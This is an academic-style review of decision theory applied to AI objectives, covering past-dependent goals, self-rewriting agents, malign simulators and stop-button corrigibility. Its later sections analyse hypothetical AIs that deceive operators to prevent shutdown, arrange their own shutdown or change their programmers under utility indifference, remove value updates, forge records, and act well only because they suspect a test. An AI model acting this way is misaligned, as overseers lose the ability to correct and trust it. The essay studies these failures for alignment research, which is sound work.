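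A deterministic program could face a similar bet whether or not physics is deterministic. Let P be the proposition that the program, starting from its Monday state and run on all the inputs it will receive by Friday, ends by taking Bet 2. On Friday, a CDT program would treat P as settled, take Bet 1 and lose.

### A bet on the laws

*Decision-making under determinism* explains the underlying difficulty. You can't affect the distant past or the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together imply what you will do, so you can't hold both fixed and suppose that you choose differently.

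The standard version of CDT holds the past fixed and lets the laws of nature vary. It follows David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. On his account, if you had acted otherwise, the past would have been the same until shortly before your act. Then a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have led you to act differently.

This causes trouble in Ahmed's other case, "Betting on the Laws". In the version in McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, you are almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true. You can take a bet that pays $1 if L is true or one that pays $1 if L is false. Suppose L is true and you bet on it, so you win. If you had bet against it, L would have been false, because a miracle would have had to occur, and you would have won anyway. Betting against L therefore never does worse. CDT permits it, and requires it if you give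 any positive probability to L being false whatever you do.

*Causal Decision Theory* (2013), the paper that introduced the case, argues that CDT can avoid the problem only through a change that commits it to incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the trouble extends beyond Lewis's account to any theory that values an act by supposing that you do it and averaging over what might then be the case. This includes EDT and nearly every form of CDT. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think more likely true than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that you raise your hand today.

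In one problem, you care only about speaking the truth, and you raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D. In the other, you get a large prize if H is true and a small one for keeping your hand down. Elga wants a theory that tells you to endorse D in the first problem and to keep your hand down in the second, as a causalist should. Write P↑ for your probabilities supposing you raise your hand and P↓ for your probabilities supposing you don't. To endorse D, you need P↑(D) to be greater than P↓(not D). It follows that:

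P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D) < P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H)

The left-hand step holds because H and D together imply that you raise your hand, so if you don't raise it, H can be true only if D is false. The right-hand step holds because if you raise your hand and D is true, H must also be true. The large prize is therefore more probable supposing you raise your hand, and if the prize is large enough, then according to the theory you should raise it. No choice of probabilities gives both of the answers Elga wants.

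### What the replies hold fixed

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds fixed both the past and the laws. You judge each option on the assumption that it is compatible with every fact your decision doesn't affect. If Bet 1 is compatible with those facts, P is false and the bet loses $1. If Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true and the bet wins $1. Suzie should therefore take Bet 2.

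Kment argues that the point of causal reasoning is to hold fixed the facts that an act doesn't affect, not to give the act credit for what it causes. Suppose the world will improve tomorrow if you or Mary presses a button today, and you know that Mary will press hers just after eight. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement. But you have no reason to press it, because the improvement will happen anyway.

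This approach is a mixture of CDT and EDT. You evaluate each option using EDT on the assumption that the past and the laws determine your act, and using CDT on the assumption that they don't, then take a weighted average. In Newcomb's problem, the result can change abruptly. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the million is equally likely to be there or not. If you are certain that the past leaves you some chance of doing otherwise, however small, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking two is worth $501,000. If you become certain that it leaves you no chance, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is reasonable, because the probability that the million is there, given that an option is open to you, jumps in the same way.

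Under Kment's rule, you should also sometimes deny a theory you think is probably true. In one example, there is a 60% chance that L is true and the past determines that you will deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and the past determines that you will affirm it, and a 30% chance that L is false and your choice is open. To judge affirming L, you set aside the 60%, which leaves a 10 in 40 (25%) chance that you would be right. To judge denying it, you set aside the 10%, which leaves a 30 in 90 (about 33%) chance. So you should deny L, even though it is 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection.

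Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* answers Elga by keeping past predictions fixed in the ordinary causalist way while letting the agent's expectation of its own act change. Elga's proof uses the same probabilities for both problems, but an agent learns the prizes before it acts. It may then expect to act differently, and so expect that a different prediction was made.

In Fusco's example, a very good predictor left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go there. If s is your probability of going, staying is worth 10(1 − s) and going is worth 15s, so going is better once s is above 0.4. In a different problem, the predictor put $20 in your bank account if she predicted you would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicted. Going is then worth $5 more at every value of s. If you start both problems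 with s at 0.25, you can end up staying in the first and going in the second, with a different value of s in each by the time you act.

The drawback of Fusco's theory is that it is permissive. It allows any act that still looks best once you are sure you will do it, so you may settle for the $10 in Hoboken when you could have had $15 in Secaucus. The theory also doesn't stop Suzie from losing her dollar. Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of p, so it ranks higher whatever she expects to do.

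McNamara, by contrast, thinks that what we should hold fixed depends on the context. An example from the philosopher Cian Dorr supports this. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is true. On Lewis's account, if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, there would have been a miracle and Frank's whole career would have been a mistake. That seems plainly false, because people discussing whether the law is true keep the answer fixed as they imagine other changes.

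McNamara therefore has an agent hold fixed the answer to whichever question matters in its decision, as long as none of its options can affect that answer and all are compatible with it. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent takes both boxes. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so the agent bets on L. Suzie's case raises two questions. Bet 1 looks better if she asks whether P is true, but Bet 2 looks better if she asks whether determinism is true, and about P only if it isn't. She can't hold both answers fixed, because some combinations of answers are incompatible with one of her bets. McNamara thinks Bet 2 is clearly right, but needs extra formal machinery to get that result when questions conflict in this way.

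Other causalists have tried different repairs:

- *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* discusses Dorr's view that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if you had acted differently. This gives the answers Ahmed wants in both cases, but Kment constructs a similar bet in which an agent that keeps the laws fixed instead of the past loses.
- Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.
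- *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes either adding impossible worlds to the standard account or redescribing the problem cases with terms that always refer to the same thing.
- James Joyce holds that if determinism is true, Suzie has no real choice to make, so she should consider only the possibility that it is false. Kment objects that an agent reasoning this way would risk $1 million to win $1 by betting against determinism, even if it were nearly certain that determinism was true.

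The main theories compare as follows:

| Theory | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CDT | Bet 1 | May bet against the likely laws | Both boxes |
| Kment | Bet 2 | Usually bets on the likely laws | One box if certain that the past determines the choice, both if certain that it doesn't |
| Fusco | Bet 1 | May bet on the likely laws | Both boxes |
| McNamara | Bet 2 | Bets on the likely laws | Both boxes |
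| EDT | Bet 2 | Bets on the likely laws | One box |

Kment's repair would be awkward for AI designers. Under it, a program that was certain its code and inputs determined its choices would follow EDT, so at the water plant it would pay 5 to publish the audit for the sake of the good news. Standard CDT avoids that but loses bets like Suzie's. Those bets are rare, because somebody has to tie the payoff to whatever determined the agent's choice. But they are a more realistic worry for software than for people, since anyone with a copy of the program could set one up.

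### Whether records keep the past out of reach

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent holds fixed whatever it can't affect. The claim that an agent can't affect the past is a separate claim about the world, and it has exceptions under one theory of causation.

*Backward Causation* (Stradis 2022) reconstructs the philosopher David Albert's theory of causation. An event x causes an event y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. To find out what would have happened without x, you change the present state of the world just enough to remove x. You then work out what came before and after, using the laws of nature and the assumption that the universe began in a highly ordered state.

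This usually makes causes come before their effects, because the present contains records of the past but none of the future. For example, if you had clicked your fingers just now, the present would still contain Rome's ruins and books about Rome, so Rome would almost certainly still have existed.

Now suppose that Atlantis existed but left no records. If you had clicked your fingers, the present would still contain no trace of Atlantis, and very few possible presents like that have Atlantis in their past. So if you had clicked your fingers, Atlantis would probably never have existed. On Albert's theory, keeping your fingers still probably caused it to exist.

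Nobody could observe the past depending on what you do now. The theory allows this only where no record survives, and without a record you have no reason to think the event happened.

Stradis objects that backward causation would then be everywhere. A carp that splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty presumably left no lasting trace, so your still fingers would have caused that splash too. Stradis answers that the records only seem to vanish. A splash makes a wave and catches a heron's attention, these leave further traces, and the information spreads out until nobody can recognise it. If so, almost every past event is still recorded.

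Even without that solution, a CDT agent using Albert's theory would think Atlantis almost equally unlikely whether or not it clicked its fingers, so neither act would be worth paying for. Where a record of an event does survive, the theory gives a physical reason to treat that event as fixed.

### Discounting and time travel

An agent might also think there is a small chance it could travel into the past. Armstrong's post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* shows how discounting the future can make that chance important. Designers often make an agent discount the future, so that it values a benefit less the later it comes. This can keep the agent's plans short or stop its expected reward from becoming infinite.

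Suppose an agent discounts by 10% a year from the day its designers switch it on. After 70 years, a benefit is worth 1/1.1⁷⁰, or about 0.1%, of what it would have been worth on the first day. If the agent thinks it has a 0.1% chance of going back to do its work at the start, going back is worth about as much as staying. From then on, its best plan is to search for a time machine. With a discount of 90% a second, which Armstrong mentions as a possible design, the agent would reach that point after three seconds.

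The agent is being consistent, because on its first day it would already want its later self to search, since nothing that self could do in its own time would matter much. If the discount also extends into the past, so that earlier times are always worth more, the agent will start searching at once. At 10% a year, an event a century before the switch-on date would be worth nearly 14,000 times as much as one on that date, and an event at the Big Bang would be worth vastly more.

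An objective that depends only on the past is even more sensitive to such chances. Because every act is otherwise worth the same, a one-in-a-billion chance of making last year's water clean would decide what the AI at the water plant did. Almost any ordinary penalty added to the objective would outweigh a chance that small.

Armstrong proposes that the designers regularly, or even continuously, replace the value of everything before the present with zero or something small, and compensate the agent so that it has no reason to resist the change. Armstrong admits that the agent could still build other agents to discover time travel and bring resources back to the present, where they would count. A limit on how much value the agent can get at any one moment would reduce this risk, and the designers could raise the limit over time.

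Commenters on the post raise several objections. One argues that if time travel were possible, going back would be valuable even without a discount, because resources would have longer to grow. The same commenter adds that the agent should consider how much its own search would improve the chance of success, not just whether time travel is possible. This seems the best objection, because a search is worth little if it almost certainly changes nothing, however large the prize.

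Another commenter thinks 0.1% is too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong answers that a steady discount eventually overtakes any fixed probability. At 10% a year, making time travel 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely would delay the search by only about 2,400 years, though that is long enough to make the problem unimportant for most systems with a modest discount rate. Armstrong would prefer not to use discounting and offers the fix for designs that need it.

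### Agents that rewrite themselves

A CDT agent that can change its own code may decide to stop following CDT in some situations. CDT holds fixed only what the agent can't influence "at the time of decision" (Skyrms, quoted in Gallow). When the agent decides how to rewrite itself, it can still influence any prediction that somebody will later make by reading the new code.

Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time will read the agent's code next week and then fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent rewrites itself to take one box, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it rewrites itself to take both, it can expect only $11,000. CDT recommends becoming an agent that takes one box, because this will cause the predictor to put the million in it.

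If the predictor filled the boxes last week, the rewrite can't change what is in them, so code that takes both boxes earns $1,000 more than code that takes one. The agent would therefore write code that takes one box if the prediction was made after the rewrite and both if it was made before. More precisely, the code's choice would depend on whether the rewrite can affect the prediction. If the predictor makes her prediction next week from a copy of the code she saved last month, the agent will treat it as settled.

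The same reasoning applies to the manager at the water plant who replaces the filters only if she predicts an audit. If she will read the AI's code in April before deciding, the AI has reason to rewrite itself in March so that it publishes in June, because the rewrite can influence her decision. An observer might think the AI was managing the news, since her decision will be in the past by June. If she had decided in February, the AI would have had no reason to make itself publish.

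Being able to rewrite herself wouldn't help Suzie, since she couldn't do it before 10 million BC. It might help the program that bets on what state it was in on Monday. If the program can rewrite itself on Sunday, it will make itself take Bet 2, which makes P true and wins $1. If it can't rewrite itself until Tuesday, it will treat P as settled and still take Bet 1.

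## Whether an objective can refer to a past event and not to its record

A past event is a safe basis for an objective only if designers can make the objective depend on the event itself rather than its record. People who expect AIs to falsify records doubt that this is possible. An AI knows the past only through records, so "do what the manager decided last week" may amount to "do what this file says" once it is programmed.

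Scoring an AI on its beliefs is a partial answer, because it can have beliefs about the manager's decision as well as about the note that records it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that designers can't do better, because agents have no direct access to the world. But when an objective depends on the AI's model of the world, mistakes in the model become mistakes in the objective. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. For a past event, the designers also have to work out which part of the model represents the manager's decision and which represents the note.

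Whether the objective refers to a past event or to its record would affect the AI's behaviour. In the earlier example, the AI at the water plant earned 10 points for doing whichever of two equally likely jobs the manager had chosen. Suppose that before reading the manager's note, the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that a contractor who sells filters has swapped it for one that says to replace the filter. The AI then reads the note, which says to replace the filter. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the manager chose that job is 0.5/0.525, or about 95%. If the objective refers to the manager's decision, replacing the filter has an expected value of 9.52 points, and the AI would give up as much as 0.48 points to phone the manager and check. If the objective refers to the note, replacing the filter is worth the full 10 points, so the AI has no reason to call.

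A good definition has to exclude forgeries, both those the AI makes later and those other people made before it looked. It also has to exclude simulations, because in a detailed simulation of the plant, the simulated manager would also be "the person who wrote the note", and no inspection of the note would reveal the difference.

### Judging the future by the values of earlier people

An AI that maximises how highly people rate their lives can succeed by changing the people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with an AI that first earns its reward by helping someone, then performs brain surgery on them so that they will reward it whatever it does. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, proposes that people as they were when the AI was created should judge every possible future. Let h₀ be the history up to that moment, D the set of people alive then, and u(d, h₀, z)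 the score between 0 and 1 that person d, as they were at the end of h₀, would give to a future z. The AI maximises the expected value of

U(z) = Σ f(u(d, h₀, z)) / |D|

where the sum runs over everyone in D, and f is a curve that makes raising a low score count for more than raising a high one. Surgery might delight the patients afterwards, but their earlier selves would give that future a low score. The list of people is also fixed, so the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

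Hibbard uses two agents to locate these earlier values. The first only learns. It observes people interacting with the world and with many separate AI assistants, each of which talks to one person, and then reports the program that best explains its observations. Hibbard proves that this agent has no incentive to misreport, because the history that determines its score is over before it reports. The second agent acts in the world. To evaluate a future, it runs its model of each person through a simulated view of that future, and the model produces a score.

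The proof guarantees only that the model fits the observations, not that it describes the people accurately. If the participants put on an act, or someone tampered with the recordings, the model that fits best may describe the act or the tampering. The modelled people also judge a future by looking at it, without having lived in it. Hibbard doesn't prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that it wouldn't cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that outcome nearly the lowest score. This seems right if the model is accurate, but the AI acts on the scores of modelled people, which could be wrong for futures unlike anything in h₀.

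Values fixed at one date can also become entrenched, as with the therapy chatbot. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends that the AI periodically relearn what people value. However, an AI that takes these updates into account when planning may have a reason to remove them from its own program.

### A recorded person and an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, also relies on the judgement of a past person, but defines that person mathematically. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what is valuable, instead of a list of valuable things. As *formalizing value extrapolation* describes the proposal, researchers collect a large amount of data about one person, such as brain scans. H is the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data, and T is an idealised computer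 with unlimited power. In a hypothetical world, H uses T for as long as necessary, then outputs a number. The AI's objective is to maximise that number.

The AI can affect the number because H can use T to simulate worlds like ours, including the AI, and base the number on what the AI does there. Nobody needs to run this process, because the AI only has to reason about how it would turn out.

The data are part of the objective's definition, so the AI would not change the objective by later forging the laboratory's files. But the output of a fully specified program is a mathematical fact, and an agent that treated all such facts as fixed would rank every act equally, as a CDT agent does when its objective depends only on the past. The proposal therefore needs an AI that treats its choice as bearing on the output of programs that simulate it.

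That requirement creates a risk that the AI will also influence H. One participant in the discussion suggests that if H reasons about the AI, the AI might acausally influence H to settle on an objective that is easy to maximise. Another answers that the hypothetical process should take no input from the AI until its inhabitants know how to let the AI in safely. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on H noticing the danger in time.

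Another objection is that the AI might not be able to understand its objective. An ordinary computer can't carry out the brute-force search, so Christiano hopes that the AI could reason about H as we do, concluding for example that H would object to torture. A critic imagines replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the data in practice. The definition would still pick out the same person, and we could still say that torture was probably bad according to it, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition alone. So designers can't assume that the AI will be able to follow every inference they can. Christiano suggests in reply that the AI could borrow people's own models of one another, or ask people. The critic doubts that it could do either without a usable model of a human, and points out that nobody knows how to define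 "torture" formally for it.

H might also change beyond recognition. A person shut in a box for a hundred years to answer one moral question could become resentful and answer out of spite. Christiano replies that H would have unlimited computing power and could first create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues. But he admits that somebody who realised they were hypothetical might start to care more about hypothetical people. If H were partly selfish, H might direct the AI to benefit the simulated people instead of us.

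Christiano presented the proposal as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he never thought it an adequate solution. In a later version, he replaced the hypothetical person at an unlimited computer with people living in the real world under an AI's protection, who say what they want their future to look like. Such people should be easier for an AI to predict. He acknowledges that people in a possible future might hide their regrets about how it came about, because reporting them could lead the AI to choose a different future in which they never exist.

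### A question that somebody has already answered

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses a past exchange instead of a model of one person's brain. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* gives the reasoning behind it, and Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sets out the mathematics. A user receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer. Both files exist before the AI starts work. The AI's goal depends on what the answer *would* have been if the question had been different. The AI cannot influence this answer, just as it cannot influence the counterfactual rewards that Everitt and colleagues propose.

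The AI has to find the original question inside its model of the world before it can imagine replacing it. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists several posts on this "blob location problem", where a blob is a piece of data. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* approaches it with a function that carves a world into the question and everything else. Each carving comes with rules for extracting data "in the same way" from other worlds and for inserting a different question. In other worlds, carvings will nearly always return garbage, but the hope is that they will work often enough for the signal to outweigh the noise.

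Suppose the question file consists of 1,000 random bits. An unrelated string of that length has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching it, so the risk of an accidental match is negligible. A contrived rule could still "find" the file in any stretch of data by flipping the right bits, but listing those bits would make the rule about 1,000 bits longer, so a preference for short rules counts against it.

Copies of the question are harder to exclude, because a backup matches it exactly and may be easier to locate than the file the user opened. If the AI imagines changing only the backup, the user still reads the original question and gives the original answer. The AI could also make new copies after it starts work, so the definition needs a way to pick out the one that the user read. The file's length and randomness don't help, because a perfect copy shares both.

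### Traces that people leave behind

The remaining proposals don't need a designated message. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues start from the observation that a robot usually begins work in a place people have already arranged to suit themselves. The fixed fact is the state of that place when the robot starts. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should too.

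The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works backwards from the present state s₀. For each possible reward function θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s₋ₜ) · Π π(a | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over histories that start in some earlier state s₋ₜ and end in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of each history. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with reward function θ takes action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world then moves to state s′. Under this model of human behaviour, people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals.

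Suppose the carpet and the path are equally convenient, somebody has made ten trips, and the carpet is still clean. A person who didn't care about the carpet would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding it every time. If the robot began with even odds, it should now be 99.9% confident that the person wants the carpet left alone. If someone laid the carpet yesterday and there has been only one trip, the robot should be about 67% confident.

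Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated environments. In one, the robot's instructions mentioned only a destination, and the shortest route ran through a vase. The robot inferred from the intact vase that its owner, Alice, had taken care to avoid it, so the robot went around. In another, the robot inferred from apples in a basket that it should go on picking apples. The method failed when the vase was somewhere Alice would never have walked, because the vase would then be intact whether or not she cared about it.

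*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* reads the same evidence more directly. It treats the present state as if people had chosen it from all the states the robot might have found, and it takes each state to represent any of the human histories that could have ended in it.

A whole room is harder to forge than a note because, like the footprints Mason discusses, it involves many separate traces. But somebody could still stage a room before switching the robot on. The robot also needs to know roughly how long people have been acting there and what the room was like at the start. If the robot wrecks the room, restarts, and treats the wreckage as its new starting state, it may conclude that this is how people like their rooms. As with the editable envelope, an agent that expected to restart could arrange the room in advance to indicate preferences that are easy to satisfy.

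### Inferring the goals of whoever built the AI

Under Vanessa Kosoy's Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), an AI detects its precursors, which are the agents without whose actions it would not be running. It then classifies them to find its users and helps those users achieve their goals. PreDCA uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about the physical world and about which programs are running in it. A forged note doesn't change who built the AI, so the AI's objective doesn't depend on any particular record.

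To infer an agent's goal, PreDCA looks for a utility function that is simple to describe and that the agent serves unusually well. The weight of a candidate U is

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Suppose one goal takes 100 bits to describe and only one random policy in 2¹⁵⁰ serves it as well as the agent does. Its weight is 2⁵⁰. A goal that takes 120 bits and that one policy in 2¹⁵⁵ serves as well has a weight of only 2³⁵, so PreDCA prefers the first.

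One reader of the proposal noticed that it can fail if all sequences of actions count as equally likely. For the goal "act exactly as this brain would", describing the brain may take an enormous number of bits, B. But if the agent makes N yes-or-no choices, only one sequence in 2ᴺ satisfies the goal, so the goal's weight is 2^(N−B). Once N is large enough, this useless goal outweighs every sensible one. Treating simple policies as more likely would fix this fault. A policy that takes B bits to describe would then have a probability of roughly 2^(−B) or more, so the useless goal's weight could not rise much above 1.

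Classifying the precursors is just as difficult. The manager who ordered the water plant's AI is a precursor, but so are the engineers, the investors and the parents of all these people. If the AI is inside a simulation, whoever runs the simulation is a precursor too.

### A past that somebody else simulated

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes how a simulator could take control of a definition. Suppose the definition picks out a person as the simplest program that explains some recorded behaviour. Beings with far more computing power might simulate the whole experiment and could then decide what the program does after the recording ends.

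*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how such beings could matter even if nobody has evidence of them. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Many programs correctly predict what somebody will type. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the Earth, and another the whole universe. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what the person typed and reproduce it. A simple set of physical laws may take fewer bits to write down than a detailed description of one human being, so this fourth program could carry a lot of weight. The inhabitants of that universe would have a reason to predict accurately until someone relied on their predictions for an important decision, and then to give the answer that suited them.

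More evidence doesn't remove the problem. If a simulated past would have left exactly the same records as a real one, then

P(real | records) / P(simulated | records) = P(real) / P(simulated)

and the AI's conclusion depends entirely on the probabilities it started with. Every proposal that relies on a learned model is exposed to some degree. Hibbard's first agent reports only the single most probable program, so if that program happened to be a simulator's, the second agent would have no alternative to compare it with.

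A simulator's ability to steer the AI could depend on the size of the reward as well as on the probabilities. Suppose the manager's note says to replace the filter, but the AI gives probability s to being in a simulation whose makers will award V points for flushing the pipes. The expected score is 10 × (1 − s) for replacing the filter and sV for flushing the pipes. If no outcome can be worth more than 10 points, the simulators succeed only if s is above one half. If they can offer 10,000 points, a probability of 0.1% is enough. Capping the objective is therefore a useful precaution, but it doesn't help if the AI thinks it is probably in a simulation.

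*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts an earlier reply, which held that the argument doesn't describe a real attack. According to that reply, if good reasoning shows that the AI is probably in a simulation, then the AI should believe so, and so should we. This may be right about beliefs, but the designers are choosing an objective, and they can want the AI to serve the manager outside any simulation, however unlikely that manager's world seems. An objective could instruct the AI to disregard every possibility in which it is simulated, but somebody would then have to define "simulated" precisely enough for a program to apply it.

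Another reply is that no real machine can run the Solomonoff prior, because it involves infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* answers that a version with limits on the length and running time of programs keeps the prior's main properties, such as making only a few more mistakes than any short, efficient predictor. Those limits could exclude programs that simulate whole universes, but a capable AI might still reason about such universes in general terms without simulating them, so the limits may not be enough.

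PreDCA is meant to exclude simulators at the classification stage. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology, the study of which simple physical laws would produce intelligent life and what such life tends to want. Its results could help an AI tell a likely simulator from a likely user. The field is hypothetical, and researchers would have to draw conclusions about alien civilisations without observing any.

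### What a successful definition would have to show

At the water plant, a successful definition would refer to the same decision before and after the AI edited the note. Copying the data into the definition achieves this, as Christiano does with the recorded person. The definition would also have to allow for evidence that the record is wrong. If the AI learned that the contractor had swapped the note, it should change its estimate of the manager's decision but keep the same objective. A definition that rules out any error in its data fails the second requirement, even though the data can never change.

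The definition would then need to pick out one manager. Wherever the AI's model contains several people or files that fit the description, the definition must distinguish the intended one by something a copy would lack. Causal history is the most promising candidate, because a backup or a forgery has a different origin from the original. PreDCA relies on it most directly. But a perfect simulation reproduces the history too, so a proof would still have to show either that the AI gives simulations little weight or that its choices don't depend on them.

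The AI must also be able to use the definition with the knowledge and computing power it has, and keep using it correctly as its model improves. None of the five proposals meets all these requirements. For a plant with a living manager and many independent records, the designers could accept a definition that meets fewer of them, since ordinary forgery is a much more likely problem there than simulation. They could give the AI a note that it has good reason to think is forged and see whether it follows the note or looks for the manager. Looking for the manager would count as a pass, but an AI that cared only about its score would also do this if it guessed that the operators were testing it.

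## Whether an objective can depend on a button press without rewarding news management

The definitions in the last section refer to events before the AI started work. Designers may also want an objective to depend on an event that happens while the AI is running. The simplest case is a stop button. The AI should run the water plant if nobody has pressed the button and shut itself down safely if somebody has. By the time the AI decides whether to shut down, it can't change whether anyone pressed the button, but its earlier actions could have influenced whether they did.

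Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, model this problem in three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which happened and takes a second action. One utility function, U_N, represents the agent's normal goal, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The researchers want to combine them so that the agent pursues its normal goal unless the button is pressed, shuts down if it is, has no incentive to cause or prevent a press, and builds other agents only if they also obey the button.

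### Mixing two goals

The obvious way to combine the two objectives is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose running the water plant is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and p is the probability of a press. The AI's expected utility is then 10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p. If it could reduce p from 0.5 to 0 by deceiving the operators, it would accept any loss smaller than 3 to do so. If shutting down were worth 15 instead, its expected utility would be 10 + 5p, and it would have an incentive to get the button pressed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the operators would press it.

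Making both goals worth 10 works only while their values stay equal. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that won the lottery would expect more from carrying on than from shutting down, and would start protecting itself from the button. After a setback, it would want to be shut down.

### Armstrong's compensation

Armstrong proposed in 2010 that the objective should make this adjustment itself. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent receives compensation f(a₁) on top of U_S if somebody presses the button:

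f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. At the water plant, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so shutting down is worth 4 + 6 = 10, the same as carrying on. This method, called utility indifference, adds compensating terms to an objective so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a given event. The compensation doesn't depend on the second action, so the agent still has the same incentive to shut down properly after a press.

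The value of the first action is now E[U_N | no press; a₁], however likely a press is. The agent therefore acts as if it were pursuing its normal goal and were certain that nobody would press the button.

One result is that the AI won't prepare for a shutdown. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery, and a version that responds to the stop button would take an extra minute to write. The AI won't spend the minute, even if U_S assigns very low utility to unstoppable machinery, because the worse the shutdown would be, the more compensation the AI receives for it.

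### The coin and the arm

The other result is a form of news management. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build an arm that will press the button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else will press the button.

| First action | If heads | If tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
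| Build the arm | 10 | 10, after compensation for the press | 10 |

With the arm in place, the button stays up only if the coin lands heads. The agent's expectation given no press is therefore 10, and it also receives 10 if the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm. The coin is still fair, so half the time the agent shuts down without achieving anything.

The same reasoning would lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in every case but the best. If it had no access to the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button for it. It would also have a reason to remove anything that causes a press after *good* news. For example, if its programmers were likely to shut it down when things were going well by its own standards, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

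Soares and colleagues compare this with EDT, citing Lewis's objection about managing the news, but the resemblance is only partial. An EDT agent with just the normal goal would not build the arm, because building it is no evidence that the coin will land heads. With the compensation in its objective, even a CDT agent will build the arm, because doing so causes its score to rise. The problem comes from the conditional expectation in the objective, so changing the agent's decision theory would not remove it.

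### The asteroid

A different approach is to give each goal a fixed weight, regardless of how likely a press is. Arbital's *Utility indifference* considers an agent that chooses the action a with the highest value of

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

The agent can have a reason to interfere with the button even though it can't change the weights. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and a hit is worth −100 under either goal. If the button has nothing to do with the asteroid, the agent expects −99. If the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid hits and not otherwise, no press means no hit. With weights of 0.75 on no press and 0.25 on a press, the value becomes 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−100) = −25.

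The agent behaves as if it had cut the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%, although it has done nothing to the asteroid. It would likewise buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing the fixed weight with the true probability of a press, given the action the agent takes. Arbital shows that there may be no stable answer. If the agent starts with a 10% chance of a press, committing to press if the asteroid hits seems to reduce the chance of a hit to 10%. But that commitment makes a press 99% likely. The agent would then prefer to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely, so the first plan looks better again.

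### Intervening on the button

Olah and Taylor's fuller proposal replaces conditioning on the button with an intervention on it. The agent considers what would happen if something from outside held the button up or pushed it down, whatever else was going on. If q is the weight on the normal goal, the agent maximises

q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)]

The *do* operator removes every causal arrow into the button, much as CDT removes the arrows into an agent's own decision. Holding the button up gives the agent no evidence about the coin, so the normal goal is worth 5 with or without the arm, and the agent has no reason to use resources to build it. The asteroid remains 99% likely to hit under both terms.

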